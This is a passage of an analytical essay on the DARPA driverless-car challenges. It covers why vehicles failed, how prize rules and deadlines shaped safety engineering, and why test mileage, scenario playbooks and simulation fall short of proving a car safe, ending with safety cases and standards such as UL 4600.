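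XAV-250 comes close to a controlled comparison because its team had replaced its own software with MIT's less than two months before the race. At a stop sign, the software mistook either a gutter or the raised centre of the road ahead for a kerb. It would normally have relaxed the rule that kept the truck waiting after about 90 seconds, but during qualifying the team had made that delay ten times longer while working on a different problem, and forgot to change it back. Officials disqualified the truck for excessive delay. When its crew reached it, the planner already had a valid path and was waiting for the timer to run out.

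Much the same kind of error delayed Talos by half a minute at a time and got XAV-250 disqualified. The comparison is imperfect because the two vehicles had different sensors, but the setting explains the disqualification well enough. Skynet's recovery mode, by contrast, got the vehicle moving again, but with fewer constraints than usual and while another car was passing.

### The five that did not finish

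| Vehicle | What led to its removal | Source |
|---|---|---|
| XAV-250 | A phantom kerb and a recovery timer set too long | McBride and colleagues |
| AnnieWAY | Drove too slowly and impeded traffic | Oren |
| TerraMax | Stood still for about 20 minutes while parking, then accelerated over a kerb towards a building | Oren |
| Knight Rider | Repeated blockages or inappropriate movements, including a stall at a stop sign | Oren |
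| Caroline | Repeated blockages or inappropriate movements, and a collision with Talos | Oren; Fletcher and colleagues |

Only the first entry gives a cause that engineers found in the software. The others describe what people at the course saw or heard. "Too slow" could mean an overcautious setting, a phantom obstacle or a failing computer. TerraMax is the most worrying case because most faults in this race made vehicles stop, while the 12-ton truck accelerated without warning after a long stop.

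XAV-250 had also shown a more dangerous fault in qualifying. After seven hours waiting in the sun, its brake controller overheated and stopped applying pressure. The truck rolled across a street onto a lawn at idling speed, and the officials' pause command had no effect because it relied on the same brakes. They had to use the separate disable command, which applied the parking brake. Golem 2 had similarly lost its pause function in 2005, when its driving software crashed.

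McBride and colleagues estimated a failure rate from the number of finishers. If faults strike at random at a rate of α per mile, the chance of driving 60 miles without one is e^(−60α). Six finishers out of 11 give

α = −ln(6/11) / 60 ≈ 0.010

or about one failure every 100 miles, close to their figure for the 2005 race. They offered it as a rough calculation. It counts only failures that ended a vehicle's race, so Boss's unnecessary U-turns and both of Talos's collisions count as nothing. The failures were not very random either, since Talos had most of its trouble near other robots that stopped and started, or on gravel. On roads with more of either, the rate would have been higher.

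### Which failures were bugs

The lane that was three metres too wide, the stale vehicle list, the recovery goal behind Boss and the forgotten timer were plain mistakes, each with a specific correction that would have left the rest of the design unchanged. The failures of TerraMax, AnnieWAY, Knight Rider and Caroline are harder to classify because the descriptions of their removal do not identify a fault.

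Fletcher and colleagues argue that, apart from the wide lane, the causes of the Skynet collision reflected hard trade-offs in perception and planning. As members of the two teams, they had some interest in seeing it that way, and their claim understates the flaw in Skynet's lane polygon. The polygon cut off the inside of a bend because of a shortcut in how lanes were drawn, and a curved boundary would have helped. Using side lasers that could not measure speed was also a choice about equipment.

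They are right on the main point, and the rest of their list is the best evidence for it. Correcting the lane width would have kept Talos in the queue and prevented the collision with Skynet, but it would not have prevented the contact with Caroline or the close calls with Odin and Ben, where Talos made the same kind of misjudgement and that bug played no part. Any vehicle in a city has to tell slow objects from still ones, estimate when a stopped car is about to move, and decide when avoiding a collision justifies leaving its lane. It also has to start moving again after an error without treating every real obstruction as a mistake.

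The race may have exaggerated how often these problems arise, because robots stop and start in clear junctions far more than people do. But the other cars had professional drivers, who adapted to the robots. They told DARPA afterwards that they found the lack of eye contact unnerving and watched the front wheels instead to judge where the robots were about to go.

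## How deadlines, prizes and rules shaped safety engineering

Teams added recovery timers partly because officials removed any vehicle that held up the others. The rules also influenced much else in the vehicles' design, including which features engineers left out.

### What danger cost, and what delay cost

DARPA's *Rules* for the 2004 desert race dealt with dangerous driving mainly by disqualification. A vehicle was out of the race if it crossed the edge of the corridor, and officials could disqualify it for exceeding a speed limit. Delay could also end a run, because vehicles had 20 minutes to clear the start line and had to pass certain waypoints by a set time.

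Officials had far more driving to judge in 2007. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) counted 150 officials, equipped with the California Driver Handbook. Staff along the course noted unsafe behaviour, and DARPA combined each team's infractions with its run times to decide the order. Dangerous driving therefore often led to a time penalty instead of removal from the race. Still, according to MIT Technology Review's *Champion robot car declared* (2007), a robot that kept rolling through stop signs would most likely not have won, even if it had finished first.

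In DARPA's Urban Challenge, a vehicle that stood still for too long was eliminated. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists excess delay directly above collisions in the evaluation criteria. Oren noted that AnnieWAY and XAV-250, which officials removed early for holding up traffic, had been the two most tentative vehicles in the previous day's practice. Talos, by contrast, hit two other robots, resumed each time and came fourth.

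Organisers had good reasons to penalise delay. A stationary robot blocks a narrow desert track, and on a street the cars behind it may move into the oncoming lane to pass. The student contest IGVC similarly ends a vehicle's run for holding up traffic if it travels slower than one mile per hour. But a car that cannot determine whether the road is clear should stop, and in 2007 a long stop was one of the surest ways to lose.

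Organisers can reduce this conflict. In 2020 the AutoDrive Challenge, a contest for university teams, gave points for technical and safety reports. It also waived the penalty for harsh braking if the car was avoiding a moving object.

### A toy example: the bold car and the cautious car

Suppose a team can enter one of two cars against a single rival, and the fastest car to finish wins the whole prize. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the cars fail independently.

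| Car | Chance of finishing | Time if it finishes | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 4.5 hours | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% |
| Bold | 60% | 4 hours | 60% |
| Rival | 70% | 4.25 hours | 70% against the cautious car, 28% against the bold one |

Suppose a cautious car fails 10 percent of the time and a faster, bolder car fails 40 percent of the time, independently of each other. In a race between them, the bold car wins whenever it finishes, so a team that cares only about winning will enter it even though it fails four times as often. A larger field strengthens this incentive. A cautious car has about a 5.8 percent chance of beating three bold cars (0.9 × 0.4³), while a bold car still has a 60 percent chance of beating three cautious ones.

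Time penalties help only if they are large enough to change the order. If officials add ten minutes to the bold car's time for dangerous driving, it still beats the rival by five. If they add 20, it wins only when the rival fails, and its chance drops to 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. The team would then do better with the cautious car. But officials also have to notice the danger. If they impose the 20-minute penalty with probability q, the bold car's chance of winning is

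0.6 − 0.42q

which is below the cautious car's 27 percent only if q is above about 0.79.

A second prize nearly closes the gap in average winnings between the cautious car and the bold one. With a single prize of $2 million, the cautious car earns $540,000 on average and the bold car earns $1.2 million. In 2007 DARPA paid the top three $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. With a second prize of $1 million, the cautious car also wins money when it finishes behind its rival, which happens 63 percent of the time, so it earns $1.17 million on average. The bold car's average doesn't change because it never finishes second.

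Requiring repeated success would have a stronger effect. If each car had to finish all three of three runs, the cautious car would win about 48 percent of the time and the bold one about 22 percent.

Real teams did not simply gamble. Stanford wrote in its 2005 technical paper, which DARPA attached to its report to Congress, that its goal was to finish within the allotted time. That was a natural aim when no vehicle had ever finished and the speed limits left little to gain from taking risks. The incentive in the example grows stronger once several teams expect to finish.

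### Safety functions that the organisers supplied

DARPA at first expected teams to provide more of their own safety equipment. An early draft of its *Rules* described a safety vehicle whose occupants could rest or change places at checkpoints. In the version that Overbot's *Public document archive* dates to 1 April 2003, after comments from potential entrants, DARPA told teams that it would provide the safety vehicle and develop the emergency stop itself.

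Using one common radio system was sensible, since officials could rely on it more easily than on 20 homemade ones. Teams still had to connect it to their vehicles and show that it worked. They also had to fit warning lights, a siren that sounded for at least five seconds before the vehicle moved, and a stop button that a bystander could reach.

The emergency stop had two modes. In the normal mode, the vehicle's own computers stopped it and stayed ready to continue. The disable mode shut down the engine or motor. The normal mode therefore relied on the system that might be failing, as it had in Golem 2's crash in 2005. Austin Robot Technology's *DARPA Urban Challenge Technical Report* describes a purely mechanical stop that avoided this dependence.

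The larger gap was in what happened after a fault. During the race, people outside the vehicle did most of the work:

| Task | Who could do it in 2007 | What a car without an escort needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice dangerous behaviour | Chase crew and course officials | Checks on its own sensors, software and brakes |
| Stop the vehicle | A person using the emergency stop | A way to stop that survives the fault |
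| Protect the stopped vehicle | Officials, who could pause every robot | A route out of traffic and a safe place to wait |
| Decide whether to continue | Officials | Its own tests, or trained staff who can assess it |

A team could win without building everything in the right-hand column. The most important thing it could leave out was a fallback that moved the car out of traffic without outside help. Most teams had part of such a fallback. *Team MIT Urban Challenge Technical Report* (Leonard, Barrett et al., April 2007) describes a module that could override the driving software to avoid a collision. If the main computers reported a critical fault, a separate controller put the car into standby and kept the brake on until the fault cleared. None of the car's five operating modes was designed to take it to the side of the road. Stopping in the lane was acceptable on a closed course, where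 officials could halt the traffic.

The Ford-led truck XAV-250 came closer to having an independent fallback. McBride and colleagues report that its throttle command dropped to zero if no valid instruction arrived for 83 milliseconds. It also had a parking brake that a relay could apply without any computer. But when the main brakes overheated in qualifying, officials had to recognise the emergency and trigger that relay with the disable command.

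Brad Templeton, a writer on driverless cars, argues that engineers should expect every part to fail and test how the rest of the system copes. Templeton (2017), in *DARPA challenge mystery solved and how to handle Robocar failures*, gives the example of a car that normally has one incident every million miles but one every 10,000 miles after losing a sensor. Driving a quarter of a mile to get off the road in that state carries the same risk as 25 miles of normal driving:

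0.25 / 10,000 = 25 / 1,000,000

A car's fallback mode can be 100 times less safe than its normal driving and still be acceptable, provided the car uses it only for short distances. Stanley could switch individual components off and on again, and MIT designed its software modules to restart after a crash, so Templeton's further claim that the early prototypes were not built to handle failures is too sweeping. But these measures kept a vehicle in the race, and teams had much less to gain from measures that ended a run safely.

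Later organisers made a safe stop less damaging to a team's chances. The Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Final Competition Rule Set*, written for driverless race cars, lets a team ask to continue after its car has stopped safely on the track. A team that dislikes how its car behaves at high speed can also ask officials to lower the car's top speed.

### What the calendar pushed aside

MIT's team had 18 months to prepare for the Urban Challenge. Leonard and colleagues wrote that, with so little time, the main goal was to get a first working version of every necessary method "in time to qualify". The team used enough processors to run each at about half capacity, because they did not have time to make the code efficient. This was a reasonable tradeoff, although the extra computers needed a generator on the car.

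Some of the XAV-250 team's shortcuts affected safety more directly. For DARPA's site visit, the team marked lanes with reflective construction tape. The tape's bright reflections distorted the lidar's distance measurements and created phantom obstacles along the lines. The team had shown that it could recognise the tape by its brightness, but this needed more programming, so it instead raised the height at which the software counted something as an obstacle from 25 centimetres to one metre. The change was temporary and suited a known course, but the same setting would miss a large dog or a fallen motorcycle.

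The truck's brakes had also failed during the site visit, after a long stop. DARPA suggested shifting into park and releasing the brakes during long pauses. The team had already thought of this but had not had time to implement it. The team made the change afterwards, but the brakes still overheated in qualifying.

On the morning of the final, the crew replaced a failed power supply and then found a bad connector when only two vehicles were ahead of theirs in the queue. The navigation system would have needed about 20 minutes to settle after a full restart, so they skipped the restart. Corrupt data remained in the system, and the truck steered hard left at launch. Officials let them try again after a restart.

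McBride and colleagues thought the intermediate milestones had made the time pressure worse. They heard from many teams that had prepared specially for the site visit, often with vehicles, sensors or software they planned to replace before qualifying. DARPA needed a way to choose among dozens of entrants, but for those teams a successful visit was weak evidence about the vehicle that would race.

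The deadline also led the team to take the cautious step of switching off functions that had shown faults it could not explain in qualifying, even though the faults were rare. It raced with the simplest stable set of sensors and software. A car company might reasonably do the same before a launch, but it could also postpone the launch.

### How Boss's team tested

Boss drove more than 3,000 kilometres autonomously during 16 months of development. The team had two test vehicles and used sites in three states, along with simulation and recorded data.

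The programme centred on regression testing, in which engineers rerun the same scenarios after changing the software to check that nothing has become worse. Urmson and colleagues describe a playbook of more than 250 driving events, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed intersection. Each entry listed the event's priority, the correct behaviour and how thoroughly the team had tested it. The team ran these tests about once a week, and daily before major milestones. After each session, the person operating the test software briefed the developers. Within 48 hours, the team circulated a report that included a list of unverified requirements.

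Between February and October 2007, the team spent 65 days on such tests. They covered less than 16 kilometres in February and more than 1,500 in the first three weeks of October. The October driving was the most relevant because the software was close to its racing version, but by then little time remained to redesign anything that failed.

The team also ran endurance tests of at least six hours or 60 miles, the stated length of the race. During one test, Boss lost all its automotive electrical power because a two-millimetre gash in a signal wire sometimes caused a short circuit. Urmson and colleagues thought that without these tests the fault might first have appeared in the final and stopped Boss there. Tests of this length would probably have exposed Princeton's memory failure too.

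An electrical failure would lose the team the prize, so it had good reason to look for electrical faults, and the same search would help make a road car safer. Other teams worked in a similar way, including Stanford, which in 2005 had a separate testing group whose members belonged to no other part of the team.

### "Teach to the test"

Urmson and colleagues warned that their playbook of test scenarios would probably not be enough for cars approaching the market, because it is too easy to "teach to the test". Engineers can keep adjusting a car until it reliably passes every scenario without making it robust to situations outside the playbook. The team knew of no formal method for proving that a vehicle would behave correctly in its surroundings.

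Lengthening the playbook has limited benefit because events can occur together. A list of 250 events has 31,125 possible pairs (250 × 249 / 2), such as a jammed intersection and a lost satellite signal. Testing each pair once in 65 days would take about 479 tests a day. Many pairs are harmless or impossible, but testers cannot tell which ones matter from a list of separate events.

XAV-250's team tested the truck at more than half a dozen places without finding a flaw in how its planning software handled roadblocks. Every site where the team tried roadblocks had a side road between the blockage and the next checkpoint, so the software could always find another route. In qualifying, DARPA blocked a loop just before a checkpoint. The only legal way to reach the checkpoint was to turn round, drive the loop in the other direction and make a second U-turn at the far side of the blockage. The software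 did not allow for this, and the truck tried to squeeze between the barrels and a tree.

Boss's team tried to reduce the problem with what it called free-for-all testing, in which people drove around Boss in normal but unscripted ways. This was an improvement because the engineers no longer chose each event in advance. But normal driving produces few rare events, and the human drivers could adapt to Boss, as they also did in the final. Urmson and colleagues wrote that such tests could increase robustness but could not guarantee that the system was correct.

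### Fifteen minutes of human help

Boss's team thought it could have saved 15 minutes, or 6 percent of the car's winning time, by asking a person for help three times. The team concluded that this would also have made much of the complicated recovery software unnecessary.

The rules ruled this out. If a stuck car can't ask for help, it must either free itself or lose, so even a recovery method that works occasionally is worth adding. Boss's behaviour at junctions shows how the layers build up:

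1. If Boss could not complete a turn, the software tried again with the whole junction as room to manoeuvre.
2. If that failed, it marked the exit as blocked and looked for another route.
3. When it had run out of routes, it chose points further and further beyond the junction and allowed Boss to leave the road to reach them.

The software takes the last recovery steps when everything else has failed, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong about its surroundings. Skynet was in such a recovery mode, with its lane boundaries dropped, when it hit Talos. Urmson and colleagues listed the ability to break the rules of the road "when necessary" among their innovations. Human drivers sometimes need to do this, for instance to pass a broken-down truck, but a person who understood the scene could often make that decision more safely than software that acts when a timer runs out.

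The ban on remote help was still useful because it kept teams from passing off remote control as autonomy, and it suited a military robot that might lose its radio link. Remote help also has risks, since an operator can misread the scene. Urmson and colleagues added that a car must not ask for help so often that the benefit of automation disappears. The organisers helped when they had to, and three of the six finishers in 2007 needed minor interventions. The ban gave teams a strong reason to improve self-recovery but no reason to design a good way of asking for help.

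### Who paid for what

Besides the $2 million prize, DARPA spent about $7.8 million on the 2005 race, which covered planning, site visits, environmental surveys, communications and the events. Much of this money paid for supervision. DARPA leased 30 pickup trucks to follow the robots, ran a radio and tracking network from four hilltop sites across 500 square miles, and used more than 200 staff in the last two weeks.

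Its report gives no total for the teams' spending, but they clearly spent far more than the cash could justify. Divided equally among the 195 applicants, the prize would have been worth about $10,000 each, while Sandstorm alone had taken $3 million in parts and labour by 2004. Economists often model such contests by assuming that a team's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, an approach named after Gordon Tullock. If n identical teams compete for a prize V and care only about the money, each will spend

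V × (n − 1) / n²

For a $2 million prize and 43 semi-finalists, the model predicts spending of about $45,000 per team, or $1.95 million altogether, including the value of team members' time. DARPA counted more than 1,000 people in those teams, so this is less than $2,000 per person. Tether had guessed that the teams' research for the 2004 race was worth several times what DARPA spent on the event.

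This was a bargain for DARPA. The teams must have wanted something besides the cash, such as research results, publicity for sponsors or the pleasure of building a robot. These rewards favour abilities that people can see. A team gains neither a prize nor much attention from a fallback it never uses, though a team that hopes to sell safety systems later still has a reason to build one.

The rewards also differed between kinds of entrant. McBride and colleagues, most of whom worked for car companies or suppliers, argued that universities had talented, inexpensive labour and little to lose from a poor result, while companies had to justify the cost and risk bad publicity. They asked DARPA to find a way of involving companies "without making all but the winner appear to be losers". They had just been disqualified and so were not neutral, but the complaint was reasonable. Companies with experience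 in designing for reliability and redundancy had much to contribute, and winner-take-all publicity gave them a reason not to enter.

By 2007 the cash prize was no longer DARPA's only direct support for teams. DARPA paid the top three teams, and a DARPA contract helped fund Boss's development. A team can spend contract money on months of testing before the race, whether or not it goes on to win.

### Papers, logs and shared code

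Openness among the teams was probably one of the contests' most useful contributions to safety. For the 2004 race, DARPA required a technical paper from each team, kept it confidential until after the race, then released everything except any proprietary attachment. DARPA claimed no rights to the teams' inventions. The 2005 papers were also public, and DARPA arranged a session where teams could meet and exchange information.

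Later entrants learned from earlier ones. MIT began testing a prototype early because successful teams from 2005 had recommended doing so. It also chose a firm to convert its cars to computer control partly because the firm's equipment had worked well on Gray Team's vehicle. MIT planned to release its own software for passing messages between computers. After the 2007 race, MIT and Cornell pooled their logs to explain their collision. Other engineers could learn far more from that work than from the finishing order.

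Testing together exposed faults that neither team had found alone. When XAV-250 first drove on MIT's practice course in California, it kept to one side of its lane because the two teams' navigation systems used different coordinate references, which differ there by about 1.5 metres, or half a lane. MIT corrected its software before the race. McBride and colleagues were so impressed by such results that they urged DARPA to provide a common test site for all teams and a public collection of their software tools.

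Shared equipment also made faults easier to trace. Stanford noticed that the hand-held radios officials used to run the event could make the Velodyne lidar lose data, and the manufacturer later confirmed this in its laboratory. The lidar was the main sensor on many teams' vehicles, so Stanford's observation was valuable to them too.

Competition still limited what teams told each other. After their joint tests, MIT and XAV-250's team stopped exchanging technical information until the race was over, so that lessons from qualifying would not give either an unfair advantage. XAV-250 stalled in qualifying at a kerb that wasn't there, and MIT's Talos, which ran much the same software, had similar trouble in the final. The vehicles had different sensors, so a warning might not have helped. Withholding technical information was fair in a race, but it would be dangerous for two companies running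 the same software on public roads.

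## 2008 to 2018: why finishing a course could not show that a car was safe

Google co-founder Larry Page attended the 2007 Urban Challenge final. Two years later he asked Sebastian Thrun, one of the leaders of Stanford's team, to start a self-driving car project. Thrun's first five hires had all taken part in the Urban Challenge, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted in New Equipment Digest (2017).

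### What the companies took from the contests

Chris Urmson, who had led Boss's team, was one of the five, and he later ran his own company, Aurora. Another was Anthony Levandowski, whose motorcycle had fallen over at the start in 2004. He left Google to found a driverless truck company, which Uber bought. His move led Waymo, the separate company that Google's project became in 2016, to sue Uber over trade secrets. Bryan Salesky, Boss's software lead, also went to Google before co-founding Argo AI, in which Ford promised to invest up to $1 billion. In 2017, Waymo still employed at least eight veterans of the contests.

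Larry Burns, General Motors' head of research at the time of the race, said that Google's founders had advanced the industry by at least a decade. He was then a consultant to Waymo, but he also recalled that car company chiefs had expected the technology to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and General Motors, Boss's main corporate sponsor, filed for bankruptcy in 2009.

The rotating lidar was also a product of the races. David Hall, whose camera-guided pickup got stuck on a rock in 2004, later developed a spinning sensor with 64 lasers. His company, Velodyne, was selling it for $75,000 by 2007 (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*). The sensor took over a million distance measurements a second, but Urmson and colleagues thought it too coarse at long range and too unwieldy for a commercial car. If its 64 beams were spread evenly over its 26-degree vertical field of view, neighbouring beams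 would be half a metre apart at 70 metres, and only three or four would hit a standing adult.

Google also continued to rely on maps made in advance, as teams had in the contests, and by the time of Urmson's *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* it was extending them to whole cities. *Autonomous Driving* (Berger and Rumpe, 2014) describes one such map, which divided the ground into 15-centimetre squares and stored how strongly each reflected infrared light. By matching its own laser readings to these squares, a car could determine its position to within about ten centimetres. The map took up only about ten megabytes per mile, so storage was a minor problem. Bad weather and roadworks were harder to deal with because both change what the lasers measure.

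Thrun's *Toward Robotic Cars* (2010) identifies changing roads as one of the main unsolved problems and says that none of DARPA's races had addressed it. That is slightly too strong, since the 2007 qualifying courses included roadblocks. Unlike a moved lane, though, a roadblock does not make the map wrong about where the lanes are.

Log replay was another inheritance. Boss's software recorded every message between its modules with a time stamp. Engineers could later play the messages back to a new version of a module exactly as if they came from live sensors, so they could rerun a rare failure at their desks as often as they liked. But this was an open-loop test, in which the other cars could not react to what the new version did.

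### The case for Europe and Japan

Engineers had been driving cars by computer long before DARPA offered a prize. Sadayuki Tsugawa's team in Japan built the first car that could follow a lane by itself in 1979, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). Dickmanns (2002) dates the first fully on-board vision systems to the early 1980s, when German and American groups began work independently. From 1986, the European programme PROMETHEUS brought together more than 13 vehicle manufacturers and researchers from 19 countries (*Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2017).

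Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, argues that PROMETHEUS gave Europe a leading position in visual guidance within a decade. He played a large part in the programme himself, but his team's 1995 drive from Bavaria to Denmark supports his claim. He also describes a German-American system that drove on minor roads and off-road in 2001, three years before the first desert race, and avoided ditches as well as raised obstacles.

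The contests also favoured some methods over others. *Zeus* (2020), a description of a student competition car, notes that the Urban Challenge vehicles relied heavily on satellite positioning and lidar, and that few teams made much use of cameras. A Mercedes later drove 100 kilometres using only radar and cameras. Urmson and colleagues explained that they had chosen lidar and radar partly because of their team's skills, and partly because they thought direct measurements of distance and speed would matter more in this race than richer images that were harder to interpret. With no traffic lights to read and no pedestrians to recognise, they were probably right. (DARPA's former director, Anthony Tether, recalled in 2017 that dummies had walked in front of the cars. Berger and Rumpe, who organised the team behind Caroline, wrote that the competition explicitly excluded pedestrians, and theirs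 is the better evidence.)

Urmson acknowledged the earlier road research but wrote that much of it faded after the 1997 demonstration in San Diego, as funding moved to the military and carmakers turned to driver assistance. By his account, the contests revived the field. That seems fairer than crediting DARPA with starting it. The contests explain who built Google's car and why it had a spinning lidar on the roof, but much less about why computers could drive.

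### Ten clean routes, then ten more years

In early 2009 Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin challenged the new team to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without intervention. According to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020), the team completed the first route by December 2009 and the last "nine months later in mid 2010". Nine months after December is September, so one of these dates is imprecise. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that the team met this goal and a second one, 100,000 miles on public roads, in its first 18 months, which also suggests that it finished in the middle or late summer of 2010.

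The ten 100-mile routes were a harder test than the Urban Challenge in some ways, because they ran through ordinary traffic. But published descriptions mention no limit on the number of attempts. Suppose a car needed an intervention at random, on average once every 50 miles. Its chance of driving 100 miles without one would be e^(−2), or about 14 percent, so it would complete a route after seven or eight attempts on average. With enough attempts, a team could complete all ten routes with such a car. Completing them therefore showed that a car could drive the routes, but the number of failed attempts would have been better evidence of its reliability.

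Thrun seems to have understood how much was left to do. In October 2010, when the cars had driven 140,000 miles, he said deployment was more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). He was about right:

- In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin with nobody at the wheel, in a car with a top speed of 25 miles per hour.
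- In November 2017 Waymo began testing on public roads near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.
- In the summer of 2019 it began carrying a few hundred selected customers without safety drivers, according to Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020).
- On 8 October 2020 it opened the driverless service to the public, as Waymo (2020) announced.

It took five years to get from the last of the ten routes to a single passenger ride, about nine to regular rides for selected customers, and ten to rides the public could book. Urmson said in 2017 that it was "comparatively easy to get to the point where it mostly works". Making it work all the time, in every circumstance a car encounters, was much harder.

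### The rule of three

The difference between mostly working and being safe can be put in numbers. Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing in every mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

After a clean record, the usual question is how high p could be without making that record very surprising. At the 95 percent confidence level, "very surprising" means a chance below 5 percent, so the upper limit is where

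(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Six vehicles finished the Urban Challenge, each driving about 60 miles. If they had driven all 360 miles without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 3/360, or one failure every 120 miles. At that rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have 100 failures a year. Even this estimate is generous, because it treats six different vehicles as one and leaves out the five that failed. The finishers also received human help and were involved in two collisions.

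Deaths are a much rarer kind of failure. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a rate that low. That would take more than 760,000 flawless Urban Challenges, or about 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

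| Record, assuming no failures | Miles | Highest rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|---|
| One Urban Challenge finisher | 60 | One failure per 20 miles |
| All six finishers | 360 | One failure per 120 miles |
| Google's ten routes, if each was a first attempt | 1,000 | One intervention per 330 miles |
| Waymo's public road driving by November 2017 | 3.5 million | One death per 1.2 million miles |
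| RAND's benchmark | 275 million | One death per 92 million miles |

The 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe would have about a 22 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80 percent chance of showing that a car was 20 percent better than human drivers if it really was.

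The formula requires far less driving for less serious events, 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Waymo's 3.5 million miles in 2017 therefore gave some evidence about crashes but almost none about deaths, and most of the case for removing the driver had to rest on other evidence.

### Which miles count

The formula assumes that every mile is an independent draw from the driving the car will later do, but real miles are not. Golem 2's memory fault, for instance, would probably have stayed hidden through hours of laps on a familiar track. Failures also cluster, as Talos's did around stopped or slow-moving robots.

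The right benchmark also depends on where the car drives. RAND's covers all American driving, including motorcycle riding and night driving on rural roads. A driverless taxi that keeps to city streets in good weather should be compared with people driving on those streets. If their death rate is half the national average, the required distance doubles to 550 million miles. The benchmark also changes over time, since the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

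The assumption that the software stays the same is probably the least realistic. RAND's hypothetical fleet would drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If its engineers changed the software every month and restarted the count each time, they could never rule out a death rate of one per 600,000 miles. Restarting from zero is too strict because most updates leave most of the software unchanged, but counting every old mile is too lenient, as XAV-250's team found when it changed one timer to fix a different problem and lost the race as a result. The formula doesn't include a way to decide how much to count miles driven on earlier versions.

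### Near misses, staged scenes and simulated miles

One response is to count something more common than deaths. RAND's figures imply about 174 reported crashes for every death on American roads. If driverless cars had the same ratio, 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would also be reassuring about deaths. Near misses are even more common. Test drivers' takeovers provide examples, and engineers can analyse each one to estimate whether the car would have crashed without the driver.

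The ratio of minor crashes to deaths among human drivers may not hold for driverless cars. People have many minor crashes because they get distracted in slow traffic, which a computer does not. A driverless car could have very few of these crashes and still drive at full speed into an object it had failed to recognise. Near misses are useful for finding faults, but nobody can safely convert them into a death rate without knowing how the car's failures differ from a person's.

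With staged tests, engineers don't have to wait for rare events to happen. Waymo (2017) reported more than 20,000 scenario tests on its private track. If testers had drawn 20,000 scenarios at random from real driving and the car had handled all of them, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in 6,700 scenarios. But people choose the scenarios, and engineers fix failures and retest, so the count is much weaker evidence than that.

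In 2008, Urmson and colleagues, who had built Boss, called the validation of urban driving systems "an unsolved problem". They explained that engineers could prove a planning algorithm correct, because it works on a map inside the computer, but could not yet do the same for the sensors and software that build the map. That would require a complete description of everything the sensors might encounter. Most of the failures in Victorville that engineers managed to explain began with errors in the car's map of its surroundings, and even a correct planner would have acted on those errors.

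Five years later, Berger and Rumpe reviewed what the finalists had published since the race. They found plenty of work on problems the race had left out, such as detecting cyclists, predicting where pedestrians would walk and reading traffic lights, though lens flare and heavy rain still caused trouble. They found hardly anything on how to develop and check the software as a whole, and only one paper dealt with reusing software components. They blamed the race's tight schedule and limited surroundings for the teams' focus on performance in qualifying and the final, and concluded that test drives like those of 2007 were not enough.

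They proposed simulation, which they had been developing themselves and had reason to favour, but the argument holds up. A simulator can run the same miles again after every software change, which largely solves the problem of relying on miles driven on older software. By 2017 Waymo was simulating more than ten million miles a day, enough to pass RAND's figure in four weeks. Simulation is valuable, but its miles cannot simply be added to the road total, because it tests the car only against what its programmers know about roads. Ten million simulated miles with no dust clouds would have missed the fault that made Boss shuffle back and forth in qualifying.

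### From mileage to a safety case

None of these methods is enough by itself, but they can be combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 10,000 miles, and that the car has passed 3,000 realistic tests of this situation without a failure. The rule of three puts its chance of failing at no more than one in 1,000. The rate of failures of this kind is then at most

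1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

or one every ten million miles. Showing the same thing by driving alone would take 30 million clean miles. A safety case is largely made of arguments like this one, along with evidence about what happens when a part breaks. It is only as good as its assumptions, here that the tests resemble real encounters and that 10,000 miles is the right figure. Its hardest task is to show that the list of dangerous situations is complete.

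The backup systems on Waymo's 2017 cars belong in an argument that the cars were safe. The company fitted spare steering, braking, computing and power so that a car could bring itself to a safe stop. Urban Challenge teams could leave much of this to the chase crews.

American vehicle regulations did not require any such argument. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that a driverless car could meet every federal safety standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall", because the standards did not address automated driving systems. Voluntary standards have since filled part of the gap. UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It calls for an independent assessment and continued monitoring once the vehicle is in use, but does not set a number of test miles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise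 when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation, as when Talos mistook a creeping car for a fixed object.

These standards give engineers a systematic way to argue that a car is safe enough and to look for flaws in that argument, but they do not provide the proof of correctness that Urmson and colleagues on Boss's team found missing. They come closer to what Berger and Rumpe wanted, because engineers who follow them also examine the development process itself.

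A safety case also has to persuade other people. In 2025 Urmson's company, Aurora, completed one for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston and began hauling freight with them. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the trucks' manufacturer asked it to, although Aurora maintained that the trucks did not need one.

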